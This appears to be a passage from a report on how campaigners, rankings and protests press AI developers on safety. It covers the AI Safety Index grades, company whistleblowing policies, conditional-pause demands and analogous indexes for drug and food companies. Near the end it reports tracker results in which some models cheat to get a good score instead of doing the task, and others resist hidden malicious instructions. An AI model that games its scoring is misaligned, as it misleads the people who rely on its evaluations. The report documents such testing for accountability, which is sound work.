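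Staff added to the pressure at both companies. KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings caught lawmakers' attention shortly before Amodei's pledge. At OpenAI, the dismissed researchers' letter drew a public assurance that the contracts were coming. Dropping METR after that would have seemed to prove the researchers right.

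The White House's influence is harder to judge. The accord came after both pledges, so it did not prompt them, but it brought in Meta and Nvidia, neither of which appears among the five posts. The accord also gave OpenAI an easier promise to keep. A company that falls short of "employee-like access" can still truthfully say it has hired an independent evaluator. Citigroup used the Equator Principles in a similar way, but Rainforest Action Network kept pressing and won more from the bank within a year.

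A law could close the gap between the two promises. On 15 September OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Like Citigroup, OpenAI has a reason to want its rivals bound by the conditions it has accepted. Until Congress acts, campaigners can ask each developer for the terms METR already has at Anthropic, which rivals cannot easily call unworkable while a competitor is working under them.

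## Company rankings outside AI: medicines, food and pollution

Campaigners who want every developer to accept METR's terms would have to press each one separately. A ranking puts all the companies in an industry under the same scrutiny at once, so campaigners don't have to choose between pressing the leader and pressing the laggard. Campaigners and charities have run benchmark indexes, which are rankings repeated at intervals, for drug makers, food companies and electronics brands.

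### Why a ranking should make companies compete

*Corporate accountability in global health governance?* (Milsom, Dumont-Leblond and McCoy, 2024) is critical of one such index but describes its logic fairly. The idea is that companies will improve in order to rank higher, because a higher rank makes them more attractive to employees, investors and business partners. This depends on four conditions.

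The publisher has to judge every company by the same criteria, so that no company can insist that only its own strengths count. Publishing the criteria also tells companies what would satisfy the ranker, which eases the hold-up problem, at least until the ranker revises them. The ranking has to name each company and give its rank, so that a company that stands still can fall as its rivals improve. Repeating the ranking gives managers a deadline and assures them that somebody will notice an improvement. The ranking also needs readers who can act on it, because last place does a company no harm if no investor, buyer or recruit cares.

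Some of those readers work for the ranked companies. Damiano de Felice, in a submission on access to medicines, writes that a poor result can be a "wake-up" call that strengthens employees who already wanted change. He also expects a ranking's reports to spread good practice among companies.

### The Access to Medicine Index

The Access to Medicine Index ranks 20 of the largest research-based drug companies on what they do for patients in low- and middle-income countries. Wim Leereveld, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded the nonprofit behind it in 2003, and the first edition appeared in 2008. The nonprofit's funders include the British and Dutch governments, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and two investment firms. In 2022 it employed 40 people and spent €3.6 million.

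Most of the data come from a survey that the companies fill in and the Foundation's researchers check against public sources. In 2022 they scored each company from 0 to 5 on 31 indicators. On fake medicines, for example, a company got 5 if it showed that it reports confirmed cases to the World Health Organization and local regulators within ten working days, 3 if it reported them but set no deadline, and 0 if it showed no evidence of reporting them. The researchers then combined the scores, giving 15% of the weight to how the company governs its access work, 30% to research and 55% to delivering products.

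Seven governance indicators each made up 2.14% of the total score, so one new policy that raised a company from 0 to 5 on one of them could add about 0.11 points. That would have lifted Boehringer Ingelheim from 13th to 11th in 2022, because its score was 2.93 and the two companies above it had 2.95 and 2.97. It would not have moved AbbVie, which was last in 2026 with 1.29, 0.36 points behind the next company.

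The ranks that Milsom and colleagues give for 2022, and the Access to Medicine Foundation for the two editions since, fit this pattern:

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| GSK | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Roche | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Astellas | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| Eli Lilly | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Daiichi Sankyo | 17 | 18 | 19 |
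| AbbVie | 19 | 20 | 20 |

Four of the bottom five companies in 2022 were still in the bottom five in 2026. The top also changed slowly, with GSK first in all eight editions up to 2022. Companies seem to value rising in the ranking. Boehringer advertised its climb in *Sustained Health Equity Progress Lifts Boehringer To Rank 6th* (2026), and Pfizer celebrated its 2021 move from 11th to 4th in *Statement on ATMI Ranking*. Neither announcement shows that the ranking caused the improvement, and Boehringer credits its 2023 change of strategy.

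The same 20 companies averaged 3.08 points in 2022 and 2.59 in 2026. The lowest score fell from 1.79 to 1.29, close to the 2008 low of 1.25. The companies may have got worse, or the scoring may have become stricter, since the Foundation has been giving more weight to results and less to promises. Repeatedly raising standards gives leading companies something to work towards, but makes it harder to tell whether any company has improved.

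### What the evaluations found

Two consultancies have evaluated the Foundation's work. Technopolis Group's *Independent evaluation of the Access to Medicine Index (summary)* (2016) concluded that the Index had sped up work drug companies were already doing and inspired some new activities. The Index's effect was difficult to separate from other influences on the companies, as the Foundation acknowledged.

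Open Consultants' *Independent Evaluation of the Access to Medicine Foundation* (2024) is more favourable. The consultants interviewed more than 80 people who deal with the Foundation, and 90% agreed that the Foundation had contributed significantly to access. Several companies gave examples, such as new departments and licences that let other manufacturers make their drugs. The number of ranked companies with measurable access goals rose from 8 in 2010 to all 20 in 2022.

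The consultants also estimated that every dollar given to the Foundation returns $57. They modelled five types of product from six companies and calculated that the companies would prevent 2.6 million deaths by 2030 if they met their targets. That figure depends on the companies keeping promises they have not yet kept. The Foundation also commissioned the evaluation, and interviews with people who work with a ranker are weak evidence of what would have happened without the ranker.

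Policies changed most. *Ten-year impact of the Access to Medicine Index* (Hogerzeil, Edwards and Iyer, 2019), a study by the Foundation's own staff, found that the number of companies with a stated access policy rose from 8 to 17 between 2008 and 2018. The Foundation reports that by 2026 companies had plans to get 69% of their late-stage drug candidates to poorer countries, more than triple the share in 2018.

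Companies were slower to make changes that cost them more. The share of products with what the Foundation calls an equitable pricing strategy rose from 33% in 2014 to 43% in 2018, and most of those strategies fell short of its full criteria. More of the drugs in development now come with an access plan, but far fewer are for the diseases of the poor. ČT24's *Velké farmaceutické společnosti ztrácejí ze zřetele nejchudší pacienty světa*, a Czech television news report on the 2026 edition, says that projects on neglected tropical diseases such as dengue have dropped to a third of their 2018 peak. Companies preferred cancer and obesity drugs for rich countries.

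Milsom and colleagues point out that nobody has measured whether the Index improved access itself, and that it has no direct indicator of what medicines cost patients. Unlike Mendez and Peacock, who could count hens, the defenders of the Index have to rely on the opinions of people close to it and on the documents companies produce.

### Two rankings that stopped

In February 2013 Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, launched Behind the Brands, a scorecard of the ten largest food and drink companies. It covered seven themes: women, small farmers, farm workers, land, water, climate and transparency. Unlike the Access to Medicine Foundation, Oxfam ran a public campaign alongside its ranking, and supporters took more than 700,000 actions, such as signing petitions and sending messages to the companies.

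Oxfam's scorecard influenced companies that campaigners usually overlook. Evidence Project's *Oxfam's "Behind the Brands" Campaign* says that Oxfam used the scorecard to win commitments from Kellogg and General Mills, which were less visible and seemed less progressive than others on the list. Most of the ten companies improved on women's rights over three years, though none reached a high score. According to Oxfam, they improved least on workers, and next least on water and transparency.

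The poor result on transparency is odd. Wilshaw (2015), in *How the Behind the Brands campaign has driven change in corporate policies*, explains that Oxfam assessed only public information to encourage openness, and that companies responded by putting far more on their websites. Perhaps they published the policies that earned marks on other themes but withheld the harder disclosures that counted towards transparency.

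Oxfam ended the campaign in 2016. Oxfam America's *Behind the Brands* calls commitments "only a first step" and describes a second programme, from 2016 to 2020, to get companies to carry them out. The scorecard measured policies, so a new edition would mostly have rewarded better policies, but by then Oxfam needed companies to change what their suppliers did on farms.

Greenpeace's *Guide to Greener Electronics* began in 2006 and reached 18 editions by 2012. Greenpeace credits it with steady progress in removing hazardous materials from products. According to the German report *Neuer Greenpeace Guide to Greener Electronics*, Apple moved up the table early on by promising to phase out PVC plastic, while Nokia led because it had started keeping its promises. Nokia held first place for more than three years. It lost the lead in 2011 after cutting its carbon emissions by 18% against a goal of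 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hewlett-Packard tops Greenpeace Guide to Greener Electronics* (2011).

After 2012 Greenpeace did not publish the guide again until 2017. It has not explained the gap in detail, but the new edition used different criteria because chemicals in discarded gadgets no longer seemed the main problem. Of the 17 companies covered, Greenpeace judged that only Apple and Fairphone had made significant progress (DW's *Apple, Fairphone pass Greenpeace test* (2017)). Both rankings seem to have been most effective at getting companies to make a particular set of cheap, visible changes, and to have lost their purpose once companies had made them.

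### Whether ratings reduce pollution

Researchers have better evidence on pollution because American law requires many plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not anyone rates the company. The main studies used ratings from KLD Research & Analytics, which graded companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones.

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Companies got their first rating because the ratings firm KLD had widened its coverage, not because of something they had just done, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rating from other reasons for attention. An earlier version, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covered more than 650 American companies. Those with poor ratings cut their toxic emissions more than companies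 with good ratings or none, and the largest improvements came from poorly rated companies with cheap ways to improve. Companies in highly regulated industries also improved more.

KLD's expansion explains when a company was rated, but not why its rating was bad. A company rated after an unusually dirty year might have cleaned up anyway. The finding that cheap opportunities to improve mattered makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since chance recoveries should not be more common among the companies that could improve most easily.

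Sharkey and Bromley (2015) asked whether rating some companies also affects their unrated peers. They compared the pounds of toxic chemicals released each year by companies that KLD added between 2001 and 2004 and by companies it left out, and tested how both groups changed as KLD rated more of their peers. Companies responded to being rated whatever grade they got, according to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*. Unrated companies also cut emissions when KLD rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that managers who expect to be rated eventually, as they might when most of their competitors already are, start improving before the rating arrives.

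Here a rating agency, rather than a protest group, made companies fear being the next target. This is some of the best evidence in any industry that pressure on one company affects others that nobody has pressured. However, a chemical plant with high emissions already has a regulator who might act on a bad rating, and unrated companies without such a regulator did not respond. AI developers face much lighter regulation than chemical makers, so campaigners should not expect a ranking alone to influence the developers it leaves out.

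Chatterji and Toffel's result favours pressing laggards, at least on demands that are inexpensive to meet. Companies at the bottom of the medicines ranking barely moved, but they would have had to change their research and prices to rise, while many polluters had inexpensive ways to cut emissions. The same laggard may respond to one item in a ranking and ignore the rest.

### How rankings fail

A company can often improve its score by changing what it publishes. Milsom and colleagues found that many of the Index's indicators reward having a policy without testing its quality. For some indicators, companies choose which projects to submit, and a plan covering a single country can earn marks. Publication is still useful when it gives outsiders something to check, but the Foundation does not release the raw data behind its scores.

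Companies at the bottom may stop replying, since they cannot fall any further and answering a long questionnaire takes staff time. Where the Access to Medicine Index gives zero for undisclosed information, its readers cannot distinguish a company with no safeguards from one that prefers not to talk. The drug companies seem to keep cooperating, unlike xAI and DeepSeek with the AI Safety Index. Open Consultants found that the Foundation was in contact with leaders at all 20 companies. Oxfam avoided the problem by using only public information, but a ranker that does this cannot see what happens inside a company. Another drawback of relying on companies for data is that the ranker needs to stay on good terms with them.

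Companies that rank highly may relax their efforts. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarises a study of KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings went on to perform worse. Measurement error could explain some of this. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's "concerns" slightly predicted a company's later pollution and violations, while its "strengths" did not predict them accurately. Companies that KLD praised by mistake would look worse later even if they had not relaxed. If the effect is real, a ranking may reduce the leader's effort while pushing the laggards to do more.

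Criteria can also suit some businesses better than others. The Foundation dropped makers of generic drugs after 2012 because it could not compare them fairly with companies that do research, and it later built a separate framework for them. Mistral has made a similar complaint about the AI Safety Index. Splitting a ranking by type of business solves this but leaves fewer companies competing in each table.

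Consulting companies about the criteria might make a ranking fairer, or just easier to do well on. Drug companies were the largest group the Foundation consulted for the 2024 edition of the Index, at 21%. When many companies score badly on an indicator, the Foundation's staff review it to check that it is "fair", but Milsom and colleagues saw no similar review when many scored well. They also worry that a lenient ranking makes governments feel less need to regulate. If so, a ranking could weaken the regulation that made unrated companies respond in Sharkey and Bromley's study.

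## The AI Safety Index: its grades and what companies did after them

The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index about twice a year, and newspapers such as the Financial Times cover the results. The institute names every company, keeps most of its criteria the same between editions, and tells each company how to raise its score with "relatively modest effort". It also campaigns for governments to regulate AI, and it organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled.

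### How the institute grades companies

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about things companies rarely publish, such as whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside evaluators. Then they gave the evidence to seven outside experts.

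Four of the experts are machine-learning academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of Montreal. Robert Trager studies AI governance at Oxford, Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute also gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation, so they would not mark down Chinese companies just for making few voluntary promises in a country that relies more on official rules and draft standards.

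Each expert graded companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best, against a fixed standard rather than against one another. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. Indicators have no fixed weights, so each expert decides how much a bug bounty matters compared with an independent audit. Because domains count equally, the four indicators on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of future AI, together count for as much as the ten on information sharing.

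### Four editions of grades

| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D | F | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
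| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Z.ai is a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI. The winter scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). At the start of December 2026, the institute's home page still listed the summer edition as the latest.

The institute's summer report gives OpenAI a C in its tables and a C+ in its text. The C is probably right, because every other company's grade is its score rounded down to the nearest letter grade, and OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

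Small differences in these letter grades mean little. OpenAI lost its C+ when its score fell by 0.03 points, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. If five experts grade a domain and one of them raises a company from C to B, its overall score goes up by about 0.03, enough to restore OpenAI's C+. The order of the weaker companies could also have changed easily in winter 2025, when only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in summer 2026, but it would have come fourth even if its score had not changed.

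The larger movements are more informative. Meta was the only one of the eight returning companies whose score rose, while xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point. The domain grades, with the winter ones taken from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), show where four of the companies gained and lost:

| Domain (indicators in 2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
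|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | B to C+ | B to C+ | D to D+ | D to D- |
| Current harms (9) | C+ to B- | C- to C | D+ to D- | F to F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | C+ to B- | C+ to C+ | D+ to C- | D+ to D |
| Existential safety (4) | D to D+ | D to D+ | F to F | F to F |
| Governance (4) | B- to B | C+ to C | D to D+ | D to F |
| Information sharing (10) | A- to B+ | B to B- | D- to D+ | C to D |

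The leading companies' grades fell most in risk assessment. The experts complained that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had let independent reviewers check its safety tests. The grading standard is supposed to stay fixed, but experts may reasonably expect more testing of more dangerous models, so a lower grade does not necessarily mean that a company did less.

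### Answering the survey

Of the changes that followed the grades, the Future of Life Institute can most safely claim credit for companies' participation in its survey, since they fill it in only because the index exists. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time" in the winter edition. He must have meant that the number had never reached five before, because the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) from that summer already included answers from OpenAI and xAI.

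Five companies answered the survey in 2026, the same number as the previous time: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not, so another company must have taken its place, most likely Meta.

The companies do not seem to have explained why they answered the survey, but the grading gives them a reason to. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and a company can use its answers to get credit for policies it has not published. Anthropic did this in winter 2025, when it described its unpublished protections for whistleblowers.

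xAI earned poor grades while it was answering the survey and worse ones after it stopped, so taking part did not make it safer. Part of the drop in its information-sharing grade may only reflect that it stopped answering. Still, xAI once thought the survey worth answering, which makes it a less hopeless target for pressure than a company that never replied.

### Whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report wrongdoing or danger, who will investigate, and how the company will protect them from retaliation. The institute grades companies on whether they publish one, and in summer 2025 OpenAI was the only major developer that did.

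OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before the first index came out, so the index did not prompt it. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders had complained in July 2024 that the company's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before contacting regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from talking to regulators. Transformer's reporter found the policy short on detail and wondered how much of it was public relations.

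In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin nonprofit, began pressing six developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its open call, *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, cited the index as evidence of the gap in publication. In late September California enacted SB 53, which protects AI workers who report certain dangers. By November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had told the institute that it would share more soon. Anthropic published a policy in December.

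AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised Anthropic as the first developer to publish its policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. This praise is generous, because SB 53 was less than three months old and AIWI itself had been campaigning for five months. The policy is also partial, since it covers breaches of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy but leaves other misconduct to rules the company had not published. But Anthropic was the first frontier developer to promise to monitor how well its whistleblowing system works.

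The index's effect is hard to separate from that of the campaign that cited it. Google, Meta and xAI faced the same index, campaign and California law as Anthropic, but none of the three had published a policy by June 2026. General pressure was therefore not enough. Anthropic probably acted because it cares more about its reputation for safety and the demand required very little of it.

OpenAI replaced its whistleblower policy with a 13-page revision on 12 January 2026, less than four weeks after Anthropic's appeared (OpenAI 2026). The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* described this as rivalry and suggested it could push other companies to follow. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old policy, but reports that OpenAI said it had begun the revision before the critique arrived. That weakens the campaigners' claim to credit, though Anthropic's example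 may still have sped up the revision.

No other company followed. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only two of the nine with a published policy, although Meta and Google DeepMind had given the institute some details or published related rules. AIWI argues that such a policy contains no trade secrets, so publishing one should put no company at a disadvantage. The two highest-ranked developers had done it, yet after six months none of the others had copied them. Leader-first campaigners expect cheap practices like this one to spread most easily. One company even sent AIWI a legal letter demanding that it stop campaigning. (Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.)

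Google loosened its rules on speech in autumn 2026, but the index probably did not cause the change. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause in some DeepMind contracts that barred staff for life from criticising the company. One researcher, Andreas Kirsch, raised it in a formal disclosure in September, and nothing changed. On 21 October he posted the clause online, and a colleague who had resigned described it to the BBC. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, and by 3 November Google had removed the lifelong ban from new hires' contracts. The index had criticised DeepMind's treatment of dissent more than three months earlier.

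### Meta's bug bounty

Meta's bug bounties, standing offers to pay outsiders who find faults in a product, now cover catastrophic risks. The institute listed them among the company's improvements in summer 2026. Bounties are an indicator in the index, so Meta had an incentive to widen its programme, but it does not seem to have said why it did.

Meta may also have started its bounty to catch up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already ran them. The experts noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership, which would also explain why it tested its models more thoroughly and published a fuller safety framework. The institute thinks approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States help to explain why five companies updated their frameworks at about the same time. Meta's new managers may have used the index to decide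 what to fix, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

### Objections to the method

Mistral's complaint that the index penalises open-weight developers is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new examples), and a developer that lets anyone download its models has little control over this. But openness doesn't explain Mistral's failing grades for governance and safety frameworks, because a company can publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy and still release its models openly. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open-weight models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral. The institute mostly advises Mistral to publish a framework and take catastrophic risk seriously, neither of which would require it to close its models.

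The grades also depend on the experts' judgement. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F. Several of the experts have publicly called for stronger action on AI, and so has the institute. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute, one by answering its survey and the other by endorsing the statement on superintelligence that it organised. The institute says it chose experts with relevant knowledge and no conflicts of interest, and it admits that there is an "inherent tension" between letting them use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent. Publishing the range of grades for each company would show how much the experts disagree without naming any of them.

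A more damaging objection is that companies get credit for documents rather than conduct, so a company can evidently raise its grade while promising less if it explains itself in more detail. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the next edition after it dropped its promise to pause. One expert wrote that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", but the panel still rated the new document higher because it was the most detailed. Meta also weakened its promise to pause, and its framework grade rose too.

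The institute concedes some of this. It cannot check what companies report, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It does not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It has responded by adding evidence about conduct. The summer edition has new indicators on serious incidents and military work. The experts also lowered OpenAI's governance grade even though its whistleblowing policy had grown longer, noting an allegation that the company had fired an employee, Ryan Beiermeister, for speaking up. Anthropic's grade for current harms went up, although the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements".

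The objection has grown stronger since October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers despite having one of the only two published whistleblowing policies. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. OpenAI denies retaliating.

No company has ever scored above C+. The institute says that this is accurate, because it grades against what safety requires and even the best companies fall far short. Russell, for example, wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in 100 million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. No developer can offer anything like that. (The ceiling is also slightly artificial, since Anthropic would have had a B- if the institute rounded to the nearest grade.)

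Harsh grading helps campaigners because the leader can't easily present its rank as proof of safety. But it may also give the leader little reason to try harder. Anthropic has been at C+ for three editions, and to improve much further it would have to raise its D+ for existential safety, the domain where the panel is hardest to satisfy.

Newspapers can use the grades to criticize companies at the top or bottom of the ranking. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the winter edition and named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline. In July 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasted Anthropic's first place with a reported link between its technology and an attack that killed around 120 schoolgirls in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system.

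### Other ratings of AI developers

Several other groups rate AI developers, but their agreement with the index is weaker confirmation because the index draws on some of their work. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. Like the index, it put Anthropic first and OpenAI second in July 2025, though it placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, and its panel does only the scoring, so the two ratings share many strengths and errors. The institute also uses the record of safety research kept by AI Lab Watch, a project run by Zach Stein-Perlman that also ranked Anthropic first. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025.

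Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is more independent and ranked companies in a different order. It measures how much developers disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. In its first edition, in October 2023, Meta came top with 54 points out of 100, helped by having released a model that anyone could download, and Anthropic got 36. The average score rose from 37 to 58 by the next edition, in May 2024, after the researchers began asking companies directly for information. As with the institute's survey, developers disclosed information fairly readily when a ranker asked for it and rewarded them.

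Two ratings launched in December 2026 are based on tests of the models themselves, which avoids the problem of grading documents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations of whether a model refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. Gray Swan, an AI security company, released a tracker covering 17 tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises the results.

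One of Gray Swan's tests measures how often a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's best model cheated in 0.8% of cases. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, which fits its poor grade in the index. Google's results varied in a way that a single grade can't show. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, but two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

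Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, which is evidence against Mistral's view that the index is merely biased. Mistral can still argue that its customers add their own protections. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, answers that a business that runs an open-weight model itself needs it to behave reasonably by default. He hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. But Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so OpenAI's first place needs confirmation from someone else.

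## Protests aimed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The three companies at the top of the AI Safety Index have also drawn most of the street protests over AI safety. Two groups organised the main ones in 2025 and 2026. PauseAI, a volunteer movement with a British branch, wants a moratorium on building more powerful models until developers can ensure those models are safe. Stop The AI Race, led by former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, wants the heads of the companies to promise to stop if their rivals do.

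### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. At the Seoul summit the year before, it had promised to report what its models could do, how it had assessed their risks, and whether governments or other outsiders had tested them. According to TIME, Google took 22 days to publish a model card (a description of how a model was built and tested), which had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, Google published detailed test results that mentioned outside testers without naming them. A Google executive had called the release "experimental", although the company had already opened the model to all its free users.

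On 30 June PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, where activists acted out a courtroom scene. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which governments and outside groups test each model and when. PauseAI said it ultimately wanted a moratorium, but for now wanted Google to keep its existing promises.

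PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) repeated the three demands on 29 August, with the backing of 60 British parliamentarians. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, signed it, as did the Bishop of Oxford, who told TIME to imagine a car maker asking the public for feedback on when the brakes fail. Volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign, and the list has since grown to 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

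*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind stood by its testing and reporting and said it was fulfilling its public commitments. The company also told TIME that its outside testers included Apollo Research, two other private groups and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It had previously declined to give journalists this information. The disclosure partly met the third demand, but only for one model. It also made Google look worse, because the company said the institute had received the model only after its release. Neither statement offered a timetable or a new definition of deployment.

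Proving that Google had broken its word was harder than campaigners thought. One critic of the letter pointed out online that Google had promised to report publicly but had not said when. The critic also thought that a deadline on the day of release would lead companies to rush their tests, and that a month after release would be better. A supporter replied that Google had plainly broken a different promise by refusing to say whether governments were involved, and that showing a model to the government institute only after release defeated much of the institute's purpose. The critic then accepted that Google had not fully complied.

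### Two hunger strikes with different demands

In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had once fasted for two weeks over climate change, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He gave the company a letter asking Amodei to halt frontier development immediately. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* reports that he wanted the company either to stop or to give him an explanation "to my face".

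Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London soon afterwards. They asked for much less, wanting Hassabis to promise publicly not to release new frontier models if rival companies promised the same. Trazzi stopped on 11 September after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Sheremet and Reichstadter carried on. Neither company immediately responded to the strikers, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*.

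A critic argued online that a few outsiders could not realistically win such demands by fasting. One of the London strikers replied that this applied mostly to Reichstadter. The distinction is fair, since Anthropic would have lost its place in the industry by stopping alone, while a conditional promise would not have immediately changed DeepMind's plans. But DeepMind did not accept this smaller demand at the time either.

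### How a conditional promise would work

Amodei has said that Anthropic can't slow down while "geopolitical adversaries" are developing the same technology about as fast. Stop The AI Race (2026) quoted this remark when it announced a march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and designed its demand to answer it. Each chief executive should promise to halt work on frontier models, provided that all other developers worldwide credibly halt theirs too and independent auditors check that they have. The plan has four steps:

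1. One chief executive makes the promise. The company carries on as before, because its rivals have not stopped.
2. Campaigners show the promise to the next company, which can no longer say that this rival would refuse to stop.
3. Each new promise takes away another excuse, until the last company to refuse has to defend its refusal in public.
4. Once every company has promised, they stop together and auditors confirm it. Each company now bears a real cost, but so do all its rivals.

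Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem that the promise is meant to solve. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither competed. Here is an example with two developers and invented scores, where higher is better:

| | B keeps building | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
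| A keeps building | 1 each | A gets 3, B gets 0 |
| A pauses | A gets 0, B gets 3 | 2 each |

Without promises, both keep building and get 1 each. Suppose A promises to pause if B does. B then gets 2 by pausing and 1 by building, so B should pause. A has given up only the chance to score 3 by building while B pauses, which B was never going to allow. If B builds anyway, A builds too and is no worse off than before.

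This depends on the auditors. Suppose B promises to pause but secretly keeps building. If the auditors catch it, A starts building again and B gets 1. If they don't, B gets 3. If the chance of being caught is d, B gets 3 − 2d on average by cheating, which is more than the 2 it gets by being honest when d is below one half. Nobody yet has a system that could detect a secret training run at every major developer, including those in China.

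The wording also lets every company keep waiting without breaking its word if each promises to stop once the others have stopped. The promises would need a trigger, such as a common date for stopping, set for after the last company has signed and the auditors are ready.

The example also assumes that both companies prefer pausing together to racing together. Statements by Hassabis and Amodei suggest that they do. A chief executive who thinks the race is good for the world, or expects to win it, would put different values in the table and refuse. The demand therefore suits safety-minded leaders best, but it has no effect until the others join them.

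### The marches of 2026

| Date | Route | Demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google | Slow down | – |
| 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco | Conditional promise to pause | Nearly 200, according to Trazzi |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco | Conditional promise to pause | Over 200 to about 400 |
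| 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall in San Francisco | A local state of emergency over AI | About two dozen, or "dozens" |
| October | OpenAI in San Francisco, as part of a nationwide protest | A freeze and regulation by Congress | – |

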